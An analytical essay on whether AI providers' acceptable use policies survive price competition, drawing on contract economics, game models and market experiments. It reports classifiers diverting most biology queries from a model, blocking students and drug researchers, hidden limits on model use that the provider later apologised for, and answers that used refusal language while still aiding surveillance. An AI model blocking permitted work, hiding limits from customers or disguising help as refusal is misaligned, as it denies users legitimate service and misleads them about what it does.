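# Can acceptable use policies survive price competition among AI model providers?

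## What an acceptable use policy is and what it costs a provider

Companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models set an acceptable use policy, the part of the contract that says what customers may not do with the product. Some companies call it a usage policy. A customer may use a model to draft letters or write software, but not to design a weapon or run a network of fake news sites. Operators of public computers, websites and social networks had such policies before AI companies did, as Klyman notes in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024).

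Enforcing an acceptable use policy costs a provider money, and the policy turns some customers away. A rival without one can charge less or sell to the people a stricter provider refuses, so it is unclear whether these policies can survive competition.

### The parts of a policy

A use restriction is a single prohibition or condition within a policy. Two large American developers, Anthropic (maker of the Claude models) and OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), put revised policies into force in November 2026. Both policies combine flat bans, conditions on risky uses, and exceptions for particular customers.

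Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since 12 November according to the contract tracker ConductAtlas, bans all customers from using Claude to design weapons, write malware, censor content for a government or produce erotica. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) include some of the same bans and also prohibit use for real-money gambling and political campaigning, neither of which Anthropic forbids outright.

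Some rules in acceptable use policies allow a use only if the customer takes certain precautions. Anthropic names eleven high-risk areas, including medical advice, credit, hiring and immigration decisions. If a bank uses Claude to recommend rejecting a loan, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it, and the bank must tell the applicant that AI produced it. An insurer can pay a claim in full without that review but needs it to deny one. OpenAI similarly prohibits automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review".

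The exceptions are less visible. Anthropic runs verification programmes that let security researchers and life scientists apply for looser safeguards, and it may write separate use restrictions into contracts with government customers. OpenAI grants "OpenAI-approved use" partner by partner, and requires its own review before any national security or police use. Klyman was concerned that regulators and the public, who read the published policy, may assume that it governs everyone, while a company in a restricted industry may have privately negotiated more permissive terms.

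Policies also differ considerably between sellers. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and xAI as of November 2025. All five companies had rules in just four of the fifteen categories compared: illegal activity, incitement to violence or hatred, child safety, and abuse of the provider's own platform. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had rules against weapons development, or against surveillance and criminal justice uses. A general ban on illegal activity may still prohibit some uses that a company's terms don't mention, but a customer who dislikes a particular rule can often find a well-known seller without it.

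### The sellers

Closed-model developers, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, keep a model's trained parameters (its weights) on servers they control and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Open-weight developers, such as Meta and Alibaba, publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model without the developer being able to monitor its use. Inference hosts run models, often open-weight ones made by others, and sell access to them. Marketplaces route customers' requests among developers and hosts. A company can play several of these roles, and several companies can offer the same model. For example, OpenAI, mostly a closed-model developer, released an open-weight model for moderating content in October 2025. Customers can use the smaller version through a host (Microsoft, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*) or a marketplace (OpenRouter, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*).

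### How a rule reaches a user

The provider of a closed model first sets its terms by contract. A business that signs up for OpenAI's services accepts OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which incorporate the usage policies by reference. This is a standard form contract, which the seller writes and offers to all buyers without negotiation. Keeping the list of forbidden uses in a separate document helps the seller because, as TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* explains, changing a contract takes both parties' agreement, while the provider can change the policy alone.

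Software does most of the checking after that. Anthropic runs classifiers, automated systems that look for forbidden content, on every request to its Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 models. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so text that the customer never typed can set one off. Depending on the subject, the system blocks the request or passes it to an older model. Developers also train the models to decline some requests. Klyman calls the rules behind this training a model behaviour policy, and distinguishes it from the acceptable use policy because it governs the model and not the customer. The two policies can differ. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though the developers' terms restricted such use.

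Repeated violations lead to action against the account. Anthropic sends warnings, bans accounts, puts whole organisations on hold and hears appeals. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous half-year. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000 of them, a little over a tenth. The ban total is hard to use as a measure of harm prevented, because it includes people who signed up from unsupported countries or broke other terms, and the company does not break it down by offence.

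A developer that has published its weights can do almost none of this. It has no accounts to close and no requests to scan, so it can only look for misuse from outside and sue. Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued over its responsible-use terms by the end of 2024, and they doubted such a suit would succeed, because copyright probably does not protect model weights.

Many open-weight models come without contractual limits on use. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2% referred to an acceptable use policy, while 61.4% carried permissive open-source licences, which do not allow limits on use. Alibaba publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the models' documentation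 pages and licences do not refer to it.

### Whom a restriction protects

Henderson and Lemley separate terms that restrict competitors from terms about "responsible use". The responsible-use terms need to be divided further to analyze how competition affects them, because some protect the customer and others protect third parties.

| Who gains from the rule | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The user | No promotion of self-harm or eating disorders | No tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional |
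| The provider | No training of AI models on Claude's outputs without permission | No use of outputs to train substitute models |
| Third parties | No weapons design; no tracking of people without their consent | No weapons development; no facial recognition databases without consent |

Buyers have some reason to value a rule that protects them, and might pay for it. A ban on copying protects the provider's own investment, so the provider has good reason to keep it whatever its rivals do. Other rules prevent harm to third parties, which economists call a negative externality. Neither the buyer nor the provider gains directly from preventing this harm, and a buyer who wants the forbidden use loses.

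The effort companies put into rules against copying fits this picture. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reported Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese developers had run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts to improve their own models by training on the answers, a technique called distillation. Six weeks later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three American companies were sharing information to detect such attempts.

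The boundaries are not always clear. Requiring human review of loan decisions looks like user protection, but the bank is the customer and the applicant is a third party. OpenAI defends its ban on using its outputs to train rival models partly on safety grounds, arguing that a copy can inherit a model's capabilities without its safeguards. That may well be true, but the ban would serve OpenAI's commercial interest either way.

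### What a restriction costs

The most direct cost of an acceptable use policy is lost customers. Early in 2026 Anthropic lost the US Department of War as a customer after refusing to allow mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to TechTarget, the department turned to more accommodating providers, including OpenAI. Few cases are that stark, and a provider can often keep a market by attaching conditions to a use instead of banning it. Davidson and colleagues point out that both OpenAI and Anthropic launched health care products in January 2026, although their terms were still cautious about medical use.

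Monitoring cost is what a provider spends per customer on detecting and acting on forbidden uses. It comes out of the margin, which is what the provider keeps from each customer after paying to serve them. Companies rarely publish figures, but OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that in some launches the company used as much as 16% of total compute on models that reason about whether content breaks its rules. At that level, there are 16 units of computing for checking for every 84 that serve the customer, so the service takes about 19% more computing than it would without the checks. The 16% is a peak, not a typical figure. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy checking and adjusts later. It also saves money by using small, fast classifiers to choose which content gets the expensive review, and by doing some of the review after the customer already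 has the answer.

Safeguards also block legitimate requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it diverted almost all biology queries to the less capable Opus 5, because it judged that Fable 5 could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. The block also applied to people asking about lab results or studying for a biology course. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a retrained classifier that cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests. Queries about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered it, so professional drug researchers could not use Fable 5 for their work.

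Anthropic's alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it built a better classifier. Either choice meant losing business, a problem that a competitor with no biology safeguards would not have faced. Making safeguards more precise also costs money, because the provider has to rewrite the rules, consult experts, produce new training data and test the result against people trying to get around it.

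### What a restriction may earn

Trust is the benefit providers mention most readily, and it depends as much on how they enforce a rule as on the rule itself. A business that builds a product on a model wants to know that the provider will not let criminals overrun the service, and it wants to be told when the provider is giving it a worse answer. Fable 5 also launched with hidden limits on using it to develop advanced language models. After customers objected, Anthropic apologised, telling Fortune (2026) "We made the wrong tradeoff" and that it would make the limits visible.

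Lower legal exposure is a clearer benefit. Davidson and colleagues note that terms allow a company to protect itself when a customer misuses its product, and Klyman describes developers using their policies to shield themselves from liability. Some rules also match the law. The American law firm Baker Donelson observed that OpenAI's 2025 rule on professional advice was consistent with new statutes in California and other states that require licensed professionals to oversee AI in health care. A restriction that the law already imposes on every seller puts a provider at little disadvantage to its rivals.

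Staff goodwill is the hardest of these benefits to price. Developers compete for a small pool of researchers, some of whom will not work on certain uses. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees signed a protest letter. A little-known inference host that runs other companies' models with a small staff probably has less to gain in both staff goodwill and trust.

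### What it means for a policy to survive

A policy can survive in one sense and fail in another, so any claim about whether competition has eroded the rules must specify the sense. The weakest test is whether the wording remains, because keeping a sentence on a web page costs almost nothing and a provider under pressure can more easily give up other things.

A stricter test is whether a rule keeps its scope, meaning that it still covers the same uses and customers. In 2024 Klyman listed OpenAI and Anthropic among the developers that banned political campaigning. OpenAI still does. Anthropic allowed more political content in an August 2025 revision, and its current policy instead targets deception, voter suppression and disruption of elections. Scope can also shrink without any change to the public text, through the private exceptions described above.

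It is harder for outsiders to see whether providers keep enforcing their policies. Klyman reported that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies in 2023, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on disclosure, includes separate questions on enforcement methods and enforcement statistics. Refusal counts can also overstate enforcement. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) documents answers that used the language of refusal but still gave substantive help with surveillance, and a count could record these as successful refusals.

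The last test is whether the restricted models keep a large share of use. A provider could keep the wording and scope of its policy and close every offending account, but the policy would still protect few people if most traffic had moved to models without one. Download rankings like those of Chae and colleagues measure this only roughly, because they count downloads rather than requests and leave out closed models.

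## Economic theory of when competition keeps or removes a contract term

Economists and lawyers have long argued over whether competition improves standard form contracts. They have mostly considered terms that hurt the buyer, such as a clause refusing to repair a faulty product. Many restrictions in an acceptable use policy instead limit what the buyer can do, for the benefit of someone else. A theory that competition gives buyers the terms they want therefore suggests that it would improve warranties but could weaken bans on misuse.

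### Market power

In *Contracts of Adhesion* (1943), the legal scholar Friedrich Kessler blamed harsh contract terms on market power. He argued that people who need insurance often cannot shop around for a better policy, because one insurer has a monopoly or all the insurers use the same clauses. They must then accept the printed form or go without insurance.

Kessler's argument assumes that a powerful seller gains from bad terms as well as from high prices, which often isn't true. Suppose a warranty costs a monopolist $1 per unit and is worth $2 to each buyer. The monopolist can include it, charge $1.50 more and keep an extra 50 cents per unit. Like any other seller, a monopolist has a reason to offer a term that buyers value above its cost, if buyers notice it.

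The market power that worried Kessler may help keep a ban on misuse in place. Some buyers would rather not have the ban, but a provider with market power can impose it on them because they have nowhere else to go. More competition gives these buyers other providers to choose from.

### Quality that buyers cannot see

Buyers can do badly even with many sellers to choose from if they cannot judge what each one is selling. George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) uses the example of second-hand cars. Owners know whether their cars are good and buyers do not, so good and bad cars sell at the same price, and owners of good cars have little reason to sell.

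In Akerlof's numerical version, car quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2. A car is worth its quality in dollars to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. If the price is $1, only owners of cars with quality below 1 will sell, so the average car on offer has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 75 cents to a buyer, and nobody will pay $1 for it. Lowering the price doesn't help, because the best of the remaining cars then leave the market and the average car is still worth only three quarters of the price to a buyer. No cars are sold, although every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

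Enforcement of an acceptable use policy is partly hidden from buyers. A hospital may want a provider that keeps fraudsters off its service, but it can't easily tell which providers do. If strict and lax providers look alike, they will get the same price, and the strict one will have higher costs. Akerlof also noted that when buyers judge sellers as a group, the returns to good quality go mostly to the whole group. One provider's careful enforcement may therefore improve the reputation of AI companies in general, including the careless ones.

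Akerlof thought guarantees, brand names and licensing could solve much of the problem. With a brand, for example, disappointed customers can retaliate by not buying again. These remedies work when the buyer minds the defect. A customer who doesn't care about harm to strangers has no reason to leave a provider on learning that it never checks for misuse, and a customer who wants to use the model for a forbidden purpose has a reason to choose that provider.

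### The informed minority

The best-known argument that competition protects buyers who never read their contracts comes from *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979), by the lawyer Alan Schwartz and the economist Louis Wilde. The usual test for regulating a contract was whether the typical consumer knew enough to choose well. They thought lawmakers should instead ask whether enough consumers shop around, a group called the informed minority, to make the market competitive.

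Their argument starts with price. If visiting another shop takes every buyer time or money, any one seller can raise its price slightly without losing customers. Its rivals can do the same, so the price climbs to the most that buyers will pay. This changes if a substantial number of buyers can compare prices without spending either. Those buyers go to the seller with the lowest price, and competition for them pushes the price down to the competitive level for everyone, including buyers who don't compare.

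Schwartz and Wilde extended this to contract terms. In mass sales it usually costs a firm too much to work out which customers read the contract, or to write a separate contract for them. The firm therefore offers everyone the terms that attract those who read the contract.

The number of readers this takes is unclear. Schwartz and Wilde complained that supporters of a 1960s loan disclosure law had simply asserted their figures. One senator thought 10% of consumers could police the market, and a national commission said it would take between a third and a half. Schwartz and Wilde's own example of a competitive price also used about a third, which later critics disputed. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen found in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2009) that only one or two in every thousand online software shoppers opened the licence.

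Even a large informed minority might not help use restrictions survive. Schwartz and Wilde's argument assumes that people who read the terms and people who don't want similar ones, and they conceded that competition for readers could otherwise produce the wrong terms for everyone else. The people with most reason to read an acceptable use policy are probably those whose plans come close to breaking it. If a surveillance company reads the policy and a student using the same model does not, competition for readers favours weaker restrictions. However, some large companies read the policy because they want a careful supplier, which favours stronger restrictions.

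Providers can also tell some of their customers apart, as their special terms for verified researchers and government customers show. A provider that can satisfy its most attentive customers with private terms has less reason to change its standard terms, so those customers' preferences no longer affect the terms everyone else gets. Private exceptions may also let a provider keep a strict public rule that it would otherwise have to abandon.

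### Hidden features

Schwartz and Wilde expected sellers to compete for attentive customers. Gabaix and Laibson (2006), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, described markets where this competition fails, even if advertising is free. Their example is a hotel room that costs $100 to provide. Guests who don't think ahead also spend $20 on parking, telephone calls and other extras that cost the hotel nothing. Guests who do think ahead can avoid the extras, for instance by bringing their own phone, but the inconvenience is equivalent to losing $10.

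Suppose 60% of a hotel's guests don't think ahead and pay $20 each for extras, the most the hotel can charge. The hotel earns an average of $12 per guest from extras, so competition pushes the price of a room down to $88. A rival that charges $100 with free extras and advertises the first hotel's hidden charges would gain no customers, because guests who understand the warning are better off paying $88 at the first hotel and putting up with $10 of inconvenience to avoid the extras. If only 40% of guests failed to think ahead, the room would cost $92, the informed guest's total would be $102, and the rival would win. The dividing line in this example is half of all guests. In general, it is the cost of avoiding the extra divided by the highest price the seller can charge for it.

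The result depends on guests having an easy way to avoid the extra, and customers of AI models may have one too. A business that learns its provider blocks certain requests can send those requests to a more permissive model and keep the rest of its work with the strict provider. That provider then loses little revenue, so its restriction may last. But the restriction prevents little harm, because the forbidden use has moved elsewhere.

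Gabaix and Laibson's model also fits a use restriction badly because informing customers in the hotel example at least protects them. If a strict provider advertised that its rival doesn't monitor for misuse, it would be telling people who want to misuse a model which provider to use.

### Why a ban on misuse is different from a warranty

When buyers are better informed, competition is more likely to preserve a warranty and more likely to remove a ban on misuse. Suppose a warranty costs the seller $1 and is worth $2 to the buyer. A seller that drops it and cuts the price by $1 makes its customers $1 worse off, and informed customers will leave. Now suppose a ban on misuse costs $1 per customer to enforce. It is worth nothing to most buyers and less than nothing to the few who want the forbidden use. A provider that drops the ban and cuts the price by $1 makes every customer better off, and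 informed customers will switch to it.

Many real restrictions fall between these cases. A ban on fraud, for example, can protect the provider's other customers as well as strangers. The closer a restriction is to the warranty, the more the older theories apply to it. Those theories give little reason to expect competition to preserve a rule that benefits only third parties.

### Owners who care about the harm

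If buyers won't pay for a restriction, the owners of the company still might. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, assumed that owners value ethical conduct and spend more on it when they have more money. His examples included child labour, bribery and manipulated accounts. When one manufacturer hires children, its costs fall and it can cut its price. This lowers its competitors' incomes, so owners who would have paid to avoid child labour have less money to do so. Those with no profit to spare must copy the practice or close.

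Shleifer thought moral pressure worked best on sellers with rents, meaning profits above what they need to stay in business. Protesters can influence Nike because its brand earns such profits, but an anonymous subcontractor is much harder to influence. This suggests that a well-known model developer with a large margin will keep costly restrictions longer than a small inference host selling the same open-weight model as ten competitors.

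He did not think the market would soon correct the problem, because "in the short run people want cheaper shoes". He was optimistic about the long run because competition makes societies richer, and richer people are willing to pay more for ethical conduct, both as customers and through government enforcement. This may be right about child labour over a century, but it offers little reassurance to a provider deciding on a rule this year.

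In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) disputed the claim that tougher competition erodes ethics. They found that even when buyers prefer the less ethical seller, a seller's conduct need not change as competition intensifies. Tougher competition makes a scrupulous seller lose more customers, but it also lowers prices, so the seller loses less profit on each one. If the seller can adjust its price freely and its costs rise in proportion to its sales, the two effects cancel out exactly.

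Suppose a usage restriction prevents harm that a provider's owner would pay $3 per customer to avoid. Monitoring costs $1 per customer, and the average buyer would pay $1.50 to be free of the restriction. The provider can keep the restriction, cut its price by $1.50, and retain the same customers it would have had without the restriction. This costs $2.50 per customer, which is less than the $3 the owner would pay, regardless of how many rivals the provider has.

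The result fails in two situations that matter for AI providers. The first is when prices are rigid. A seller that can't cut its price to keep customers competes by loosening its standards. Flat monthly subscriptions whose prices rarely change may have a somewhat similar effect. The second is when a scrupulous seller is close to breaking even. Suppose lax providers spend $5 to serve a customer and competition has pushed their price down to $5. A strict provider spends $6 and must charge $3.50 to keep its customers. Its owner may believe that the harm prevented is worth losing $2.50 on each customer, but the company will run out of money.

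In Shleifer's model, the owner gives up scruples gradually as income falls, whereas in Dewatripont and Tirole's, the owner values preventing harm equally at any level of profit and stops only when the company can no longer pay for it. The difference therefore matters most for providers with healthy profits. If a provider has almost no profit, the restriction is at risk under both models.

### A worked example

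A provider that cares only about money can also have reason to keep a restriction, and a simple calculation gives the conditions. Let m be its margin per customer after paying for monitoring, and c the monitoring cost per customer. The restriction drives away a share b of potential customers. A share a would leave if the provider dropped it, perhaps because they want a supplier with a clean reputation. Dropping it also brings an expected legal and reputational cost of L per customer. The provider keeps the restriction when

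(1 − b)m ≥ (1 − a)(m + c) − L

The left side is the provider's profit with the restriction. The right side is its profit without the restriction, when it loses a different group of customers, saves the monitoring cost on those who stay, and bears the cost L.

Suppose monitoring costs $1 per customer, the restriction drives away 5% of customers, and L is zero. If serving a customer costs $5 before monitoring, monitoring adds 20%, close to the 19% implied by OpenAI's peak spending on safety checks. At a price of $12, the provider earns $6 per customer, or $570 from the 95 it keeps out of every 100 potential customers. Without the restriction, it would earn $7 per customer and match that profit with about 81 customers. The restriction therefore survives only if at least 18.6% of customers would leave if the provider dropped it.

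If competition pushes the price down to $7, the provider's margin with the restriction is $1 and its profit is $95. Without the restriction, the margin doubles to $2, so 47.5 customers would bring in the same profit. Dropping the restriction would lower profit only if more than 52.5% of customers left.

When margins are thin, a larger share of customers would have to leave to make ending monitoring unprofitable, because ending it still saves $1 per customer while each customer is worth less. Each customer who leaves in protest takes away $7 of profit at the higher price but only $2 at the lower price. The table gives this share for several margins and values of L.

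| Margin after monitoring | L = $0 | L = $0.50 | L = $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 9.5% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| $6 | 18.6% | 11.4% | 4.3% |
| $2 | 36.7% | 20.0% | 3.3% |
| $1 | 52.5% | 27.5% | 2.5% |

In the last column, the provider expects dropping the rule to cost as much as monitoring does, so thin margins no longer make the rule harder to justify. When prices fall, a legal penalty stays the same size, but the profit from keeping a customer shrinks. Under heavy price competition, liability is therefore likely to protect a restriction better than customers' approval does.

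The price can also fall below the careful provider's costs. A rival that skips monitoring can serve a customer for $5, so it can profitably charge $5.50. If the careful provider matches that price, it loses 50 cents on every customer it keeps, because its cost is $6. No value of a can sustain the restriction at that price. The provider has to find customers who will pay more, face a large enough L, subsidise the service from another business, or drop the restriction.

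The formula treats a and b as fixed, but competition changes both. As more permissive models appear, the restriction drives away more people because they have somewhere else to go. Customers who want a strict provider may also become more willing to leave if another strict provider exists. The formula also holds the price fixed, although some customers might pay extra for a service with fewer criminals on it. It is better at showing the direction of each factor's effect than at predicting what a particular company will do.

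It also assumes that customers notice. If a provider quietly stops monitoring, hardly anyone will leave, so a is close to zero and only the risk of exposure deters the provider. With a $6 margin, L would have to reach $1.30 per customer to deter it.

### Two providers and one rule

The analysis so far has treated rivals' behaviour as fixed. Two providers might both drop the restriction even though both would prefer that everyone kept it. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) analyses this kind of problem as a game in which two AI companies each cooperate or defect.

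Suppose each of two identical providers has 100 customers, a margin of $6 and a monitoring cost of $1. If one drops the restriction, it takes 20 customers from the other. The table gives one provider's profit for each combination of choices.

| | Rival keeps the restriction | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider keeps it | $600 | $480 |
| Provider drops it | $840 | $500 |

Suppose two AI providers both enforce a usage restriction, and each earns $6 from each of 100 customers, or $600. If one drops the restriction, it earns $7 from each of 120 customers, or $840, while its rival earns $6 from each of 80, or $480. If both drop it, neither gains customers, and competition passes the saving on monitoring to buyers through lower prices. Assuming that scandals, lost trust or new regulation then cost each provider $1 per customer, each earns $500. Dropping the restriction pays better whatever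 the rival does, so both drop it, although each would earn $100 more if both kept it.

Without the assumed $1 loss, both providers would earn $600 with or without the rule, so neither would have a financial reason to regret losing it. Askell and colleagues make the same distinction, treating competition that harms the public as a collective action problem for the companies only if it also leaves them worse off. If the harm a restriction prevents never reduces the industry's profits, providers have no reason to cooperate to keep the restriction unless their owners care about the harm.

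**Product differentiation** reduces the number of customers who switch providers, but that alone doesn't protect the restriction. Even if nobody switched, a provider that dropped the rule would save $100 on monitoring and earn $700 instead of $600. Differentiation protects the restriction when enough customers chose the provider for its strictness. If 20 of its 100 customers would leave and no new ones would arrive, dropping the rule would reduce its earnings to $560. Differentiation can also support higher margins, which make those customers more worth keeping.

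In a milder version of the game, the loss of careful customers cuts the profit of a provider that drops the restriction alone from $840 to $560, and the other three figures stay the same. Each provider then earns more by matching its rival's choice. With these figures, a provider should keep the restriction if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that its rival will. Askell and colleagues argue that companies can raise such expectations by being open about what they intend and do.

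**Repeated dealing** can give a provider a reason to keep the rule, because a rival can respond if it is dropped. If one provider in the original table drops the rule and the other does the same from the next period onwards, the first earns $840 once and $500 in each later period, instead of a steady $600. Keeping the rule is more profitable if the provider values a dollar of next period's profit at about 71 cents or more today. A company that expects to run out of money may value future profit less than that.

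The rival must also notice the change before it can respond. If it takes two periods to discover that monitoring has stopped, the required value rises to about 84 cents. Askell and colleagues point out that companies may disagree about whether someone has broken an understanding, since safety effort comes in degrees. A provider might cut its monitoring by a third, or mistake a rival's technical failure for a deliberate cut. Some willingness to forgive can prevent a single error from ending the arrangement.

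**Liability** raises the provider's own costs, so it doesn't require trust. In the original table, an expected liability cost above $2 per customer would make dropping the rule unprofitable even against a rival that kept it. But it is difficult to make a company pay. Askell and colleagues note that AI harms may be spread over many people and hard to trace to one firm, and that a very large harm may exceed what the firm can pay. A small host with few assets may treat a penalty it could never pay as if it were much smaller.

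**A shared rule** stops sellers from dropping the restriction or penalizes those that do. If every seller must monitor, each has a cost of $6 in the earlier example, and none can profitably undercut a careful provider by skipping the work. A legislature could impose such a rule. Companies could in principle adopt one together, though antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to. Either way, the rule binds only the companies it covers. Askell and colleagues warn that AI companies can relocate, which makes governments compete with each other, and users can run an open-weight model themselves without a seller.

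Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies don't sacrifice safety to compete, given how much they gain from reaching the market quickly. They thought the most likely explanation was that regulation, liability, self-regulation and market forces make those companies bear more of the cost of failure. AI companies face weaker versions of the same pressures because customers and regulators find it hard to judge how safe a model is.

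### Races to develop AI

People often use "race to the bottom" for a different problem, in which developers neglect safety to finish first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the standard model, which is by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0, which guarantees a disaster, and 1, which rules one out. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.

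How much safety the leader chooses depends on the size of its lead and how much each team wants to avoid losing. Suppose losing to a rival is 40% as bad as a disaster, and every team knows the others' capabilities. A leader ahead by 0.4 or more chooses complete safety. A leader ahead by only 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.25, which leaves a 75% chance of disaster. More competitors usually mean a smaller lead and therefore more risk. Bova and colleagues found that a promise to give away part of any enormous profits would reduce the danger, because losing the race would matter less.

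In these models, safety slows a competitor in a race for a single prize. They apply quite well to a safety condition that postpones a release, such as holding back an AI model until a better biology classifier is ready, but poorly to a use restriction on a model already on sale. Monitoring costs the provider money for every customer every month, with no end point, and a rival can undercut the provider at any time.

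## Experiments on whether buyers reward terms that protect others

Whether a restriction pays for itself depends largely on what share of customers would leave if the provider dropped it. In the worked example above, that share had to be at least 18.6% at a margin of $6 per customer and 52.5% at a margin of $1. The real share can't be worked out from theory, but experiments give some idea of it. Many of them record only what people say they prefer, which is weaker evidence than what people do when acting on that preference costs them money.

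### Trading at a stranger's expense

*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) gave people a choice between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were real, surplus animals that a laboratory would otherwise have killed, and participants watched a video of mice suffocating in gas before they decided. Some people chose alone between €10 and the mouse. Others bargained in pairs of one buyer and one seller over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. Of the 124 people who chose alone, 46% took the money. Of the 36 sellers, 72% accepted €10 or less. When many buyers and sellers traded together, the price of a mouse's life fell steeply. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

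The economists Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, called Falk and Szech's conclusion unfounded and thought the results pointed the other way. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointed out that people who chose alone did so once, while the traders bargained for ten rounds. Falk and Szech classified each trader by the lowest price he or she accepted in any round, so traders had ten chances to give in to a low price instead of one.

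To separate the two effects, they ran all four combinations with 604 students in Zurich. Instead of a mouse's life, participants could give up a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for a leprosy patient's surgery in India, in return for up to 20 francs for themselves. The table gives the share who accepted 10 francs or less.

| | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
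| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing the top left figure with the bottom right one almost exactly reproduces Falk and Szech's result. But the market made hardly any difference when both settings had the same number of rounds. Using each person's median price over the ten rounds, instead of the lowest, the figure was about 57% in both settings.

In the same data, the share of participants who never made or accepted an offer at any price matters more for use restrictions. It was 15% in the ten-round market and 44% in the one-round market, so some people won't harm a stranger for a small sum, even in a market. The experiment doesn't show how many would hold out for a large sum, since the most anyone could earn was 20 francs. The traders also changed partners every round, so nobody could punish a partner for bad behaviour or earn a good reputation, as a provider and its customers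 can over several years.

A single experiment is a poor guide to whether competition affects moral behaviour. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked research teams to design their own online tests of the question, and ran 45 of them with 18,123 participants. In one test, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competitive version earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, people decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity after a contest for a £10 prize.

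Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by 0.085 standard deviations. A randomly picked person from a competitive group would be more ethical than one from a non-competitive group about 48% of the time, instead of 50%. Results varied across designs much more than chance would explain. Competition clearly worsened behaviour in four designs and clearly improved it in one. Huber and colleagues calculated that a team picking one design at random could expect an effect anywhere from −0.48 to 0.31, which is a reason for caution about every single-design result in this section. They found no clear effect in the half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly.

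Most of the 45 designs measured cheating, donations or generosity between players. Their results are relevant to whether competitive pressure makes a seller less scrupulous, and suggest that any such effect on individuals is small. They provide little evidence on whether buyers will pay to protect other people.

### Paying more to spare someone

Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, built a laboratory market in which firms could make a product cheaply and harm a third party, or spend more and avoid the harm. Many Swiss consumers and firms kept choosing the harmless product, which sold at a higher price. This held when more sellers competed and when buyers knew less about the products.

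Consumers in the Swiss sample still made the fair choice about 14 percentage points less often in the market than when deciding alone, though the gap was not statistically significant in every analysis. Harmful production was more common in the Chinese sample, even though the Chinese participants cared as much about others outside the market. A later experiment replicated the main result, and FORRT, which keeps a database of replications, lists it as successful in its atlas entry on *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*. In that experiment, people's willingness to avoid harm depended only slightly on whether it fell on one person or was spread over many. That is mildly encouraging for AI, where a lax provider may harm thousands of people a little each.

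Shoppers in real stores behave similarly, within limits. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, put Fair Trade labels on coffee in a large American grocery chain and compared sales with those of the same coffee under a placebo label. The Fair Trade label raised sales of the two most popular coffees by almost 10%.

They also raised the prices. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady after an 8% increase, but a 9% increase cut sales of the cheaper one by 30%. That is a price elasticity of about −3.3, meaning that sales fell about 3.3% for each 1% increase in price. Buyers of the more expensive coffee would pay a little more for the ethical version, while buyers of the cheaper one would choose it only if it cost nothing extra.

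If a label adds 10% to sales, removing it loses about 9%. In the worked example, an AI provider that lost 9% of its customers by dropping a use restriction would still make more money. At a margin of $6, dropping the restriction loses money only if more than 18.6% of customers leave, and even at a margin of $20 the figure is 9.5%. Coffee is a loose comparison, and it probably overstates how much AI customers would reward a restriction, because a Fair Trade label is printed on the bag, whereas customers have to look up a provider's rules on surveillance. The label also doesn't make the coffee less useful, while a use restriction limits what customers can do with a model.

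### When someone else would sell anyway

In most of these laboratory markets, a participant who refused to trade prevented some harm, which sellers in real markets often can't do by refusing. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, call the resulting excuse the replacement logic: if I don't sell, someone else will. Tony Blair in 2002 and Boris Johnson in 2016 used it to defend British arms exports.

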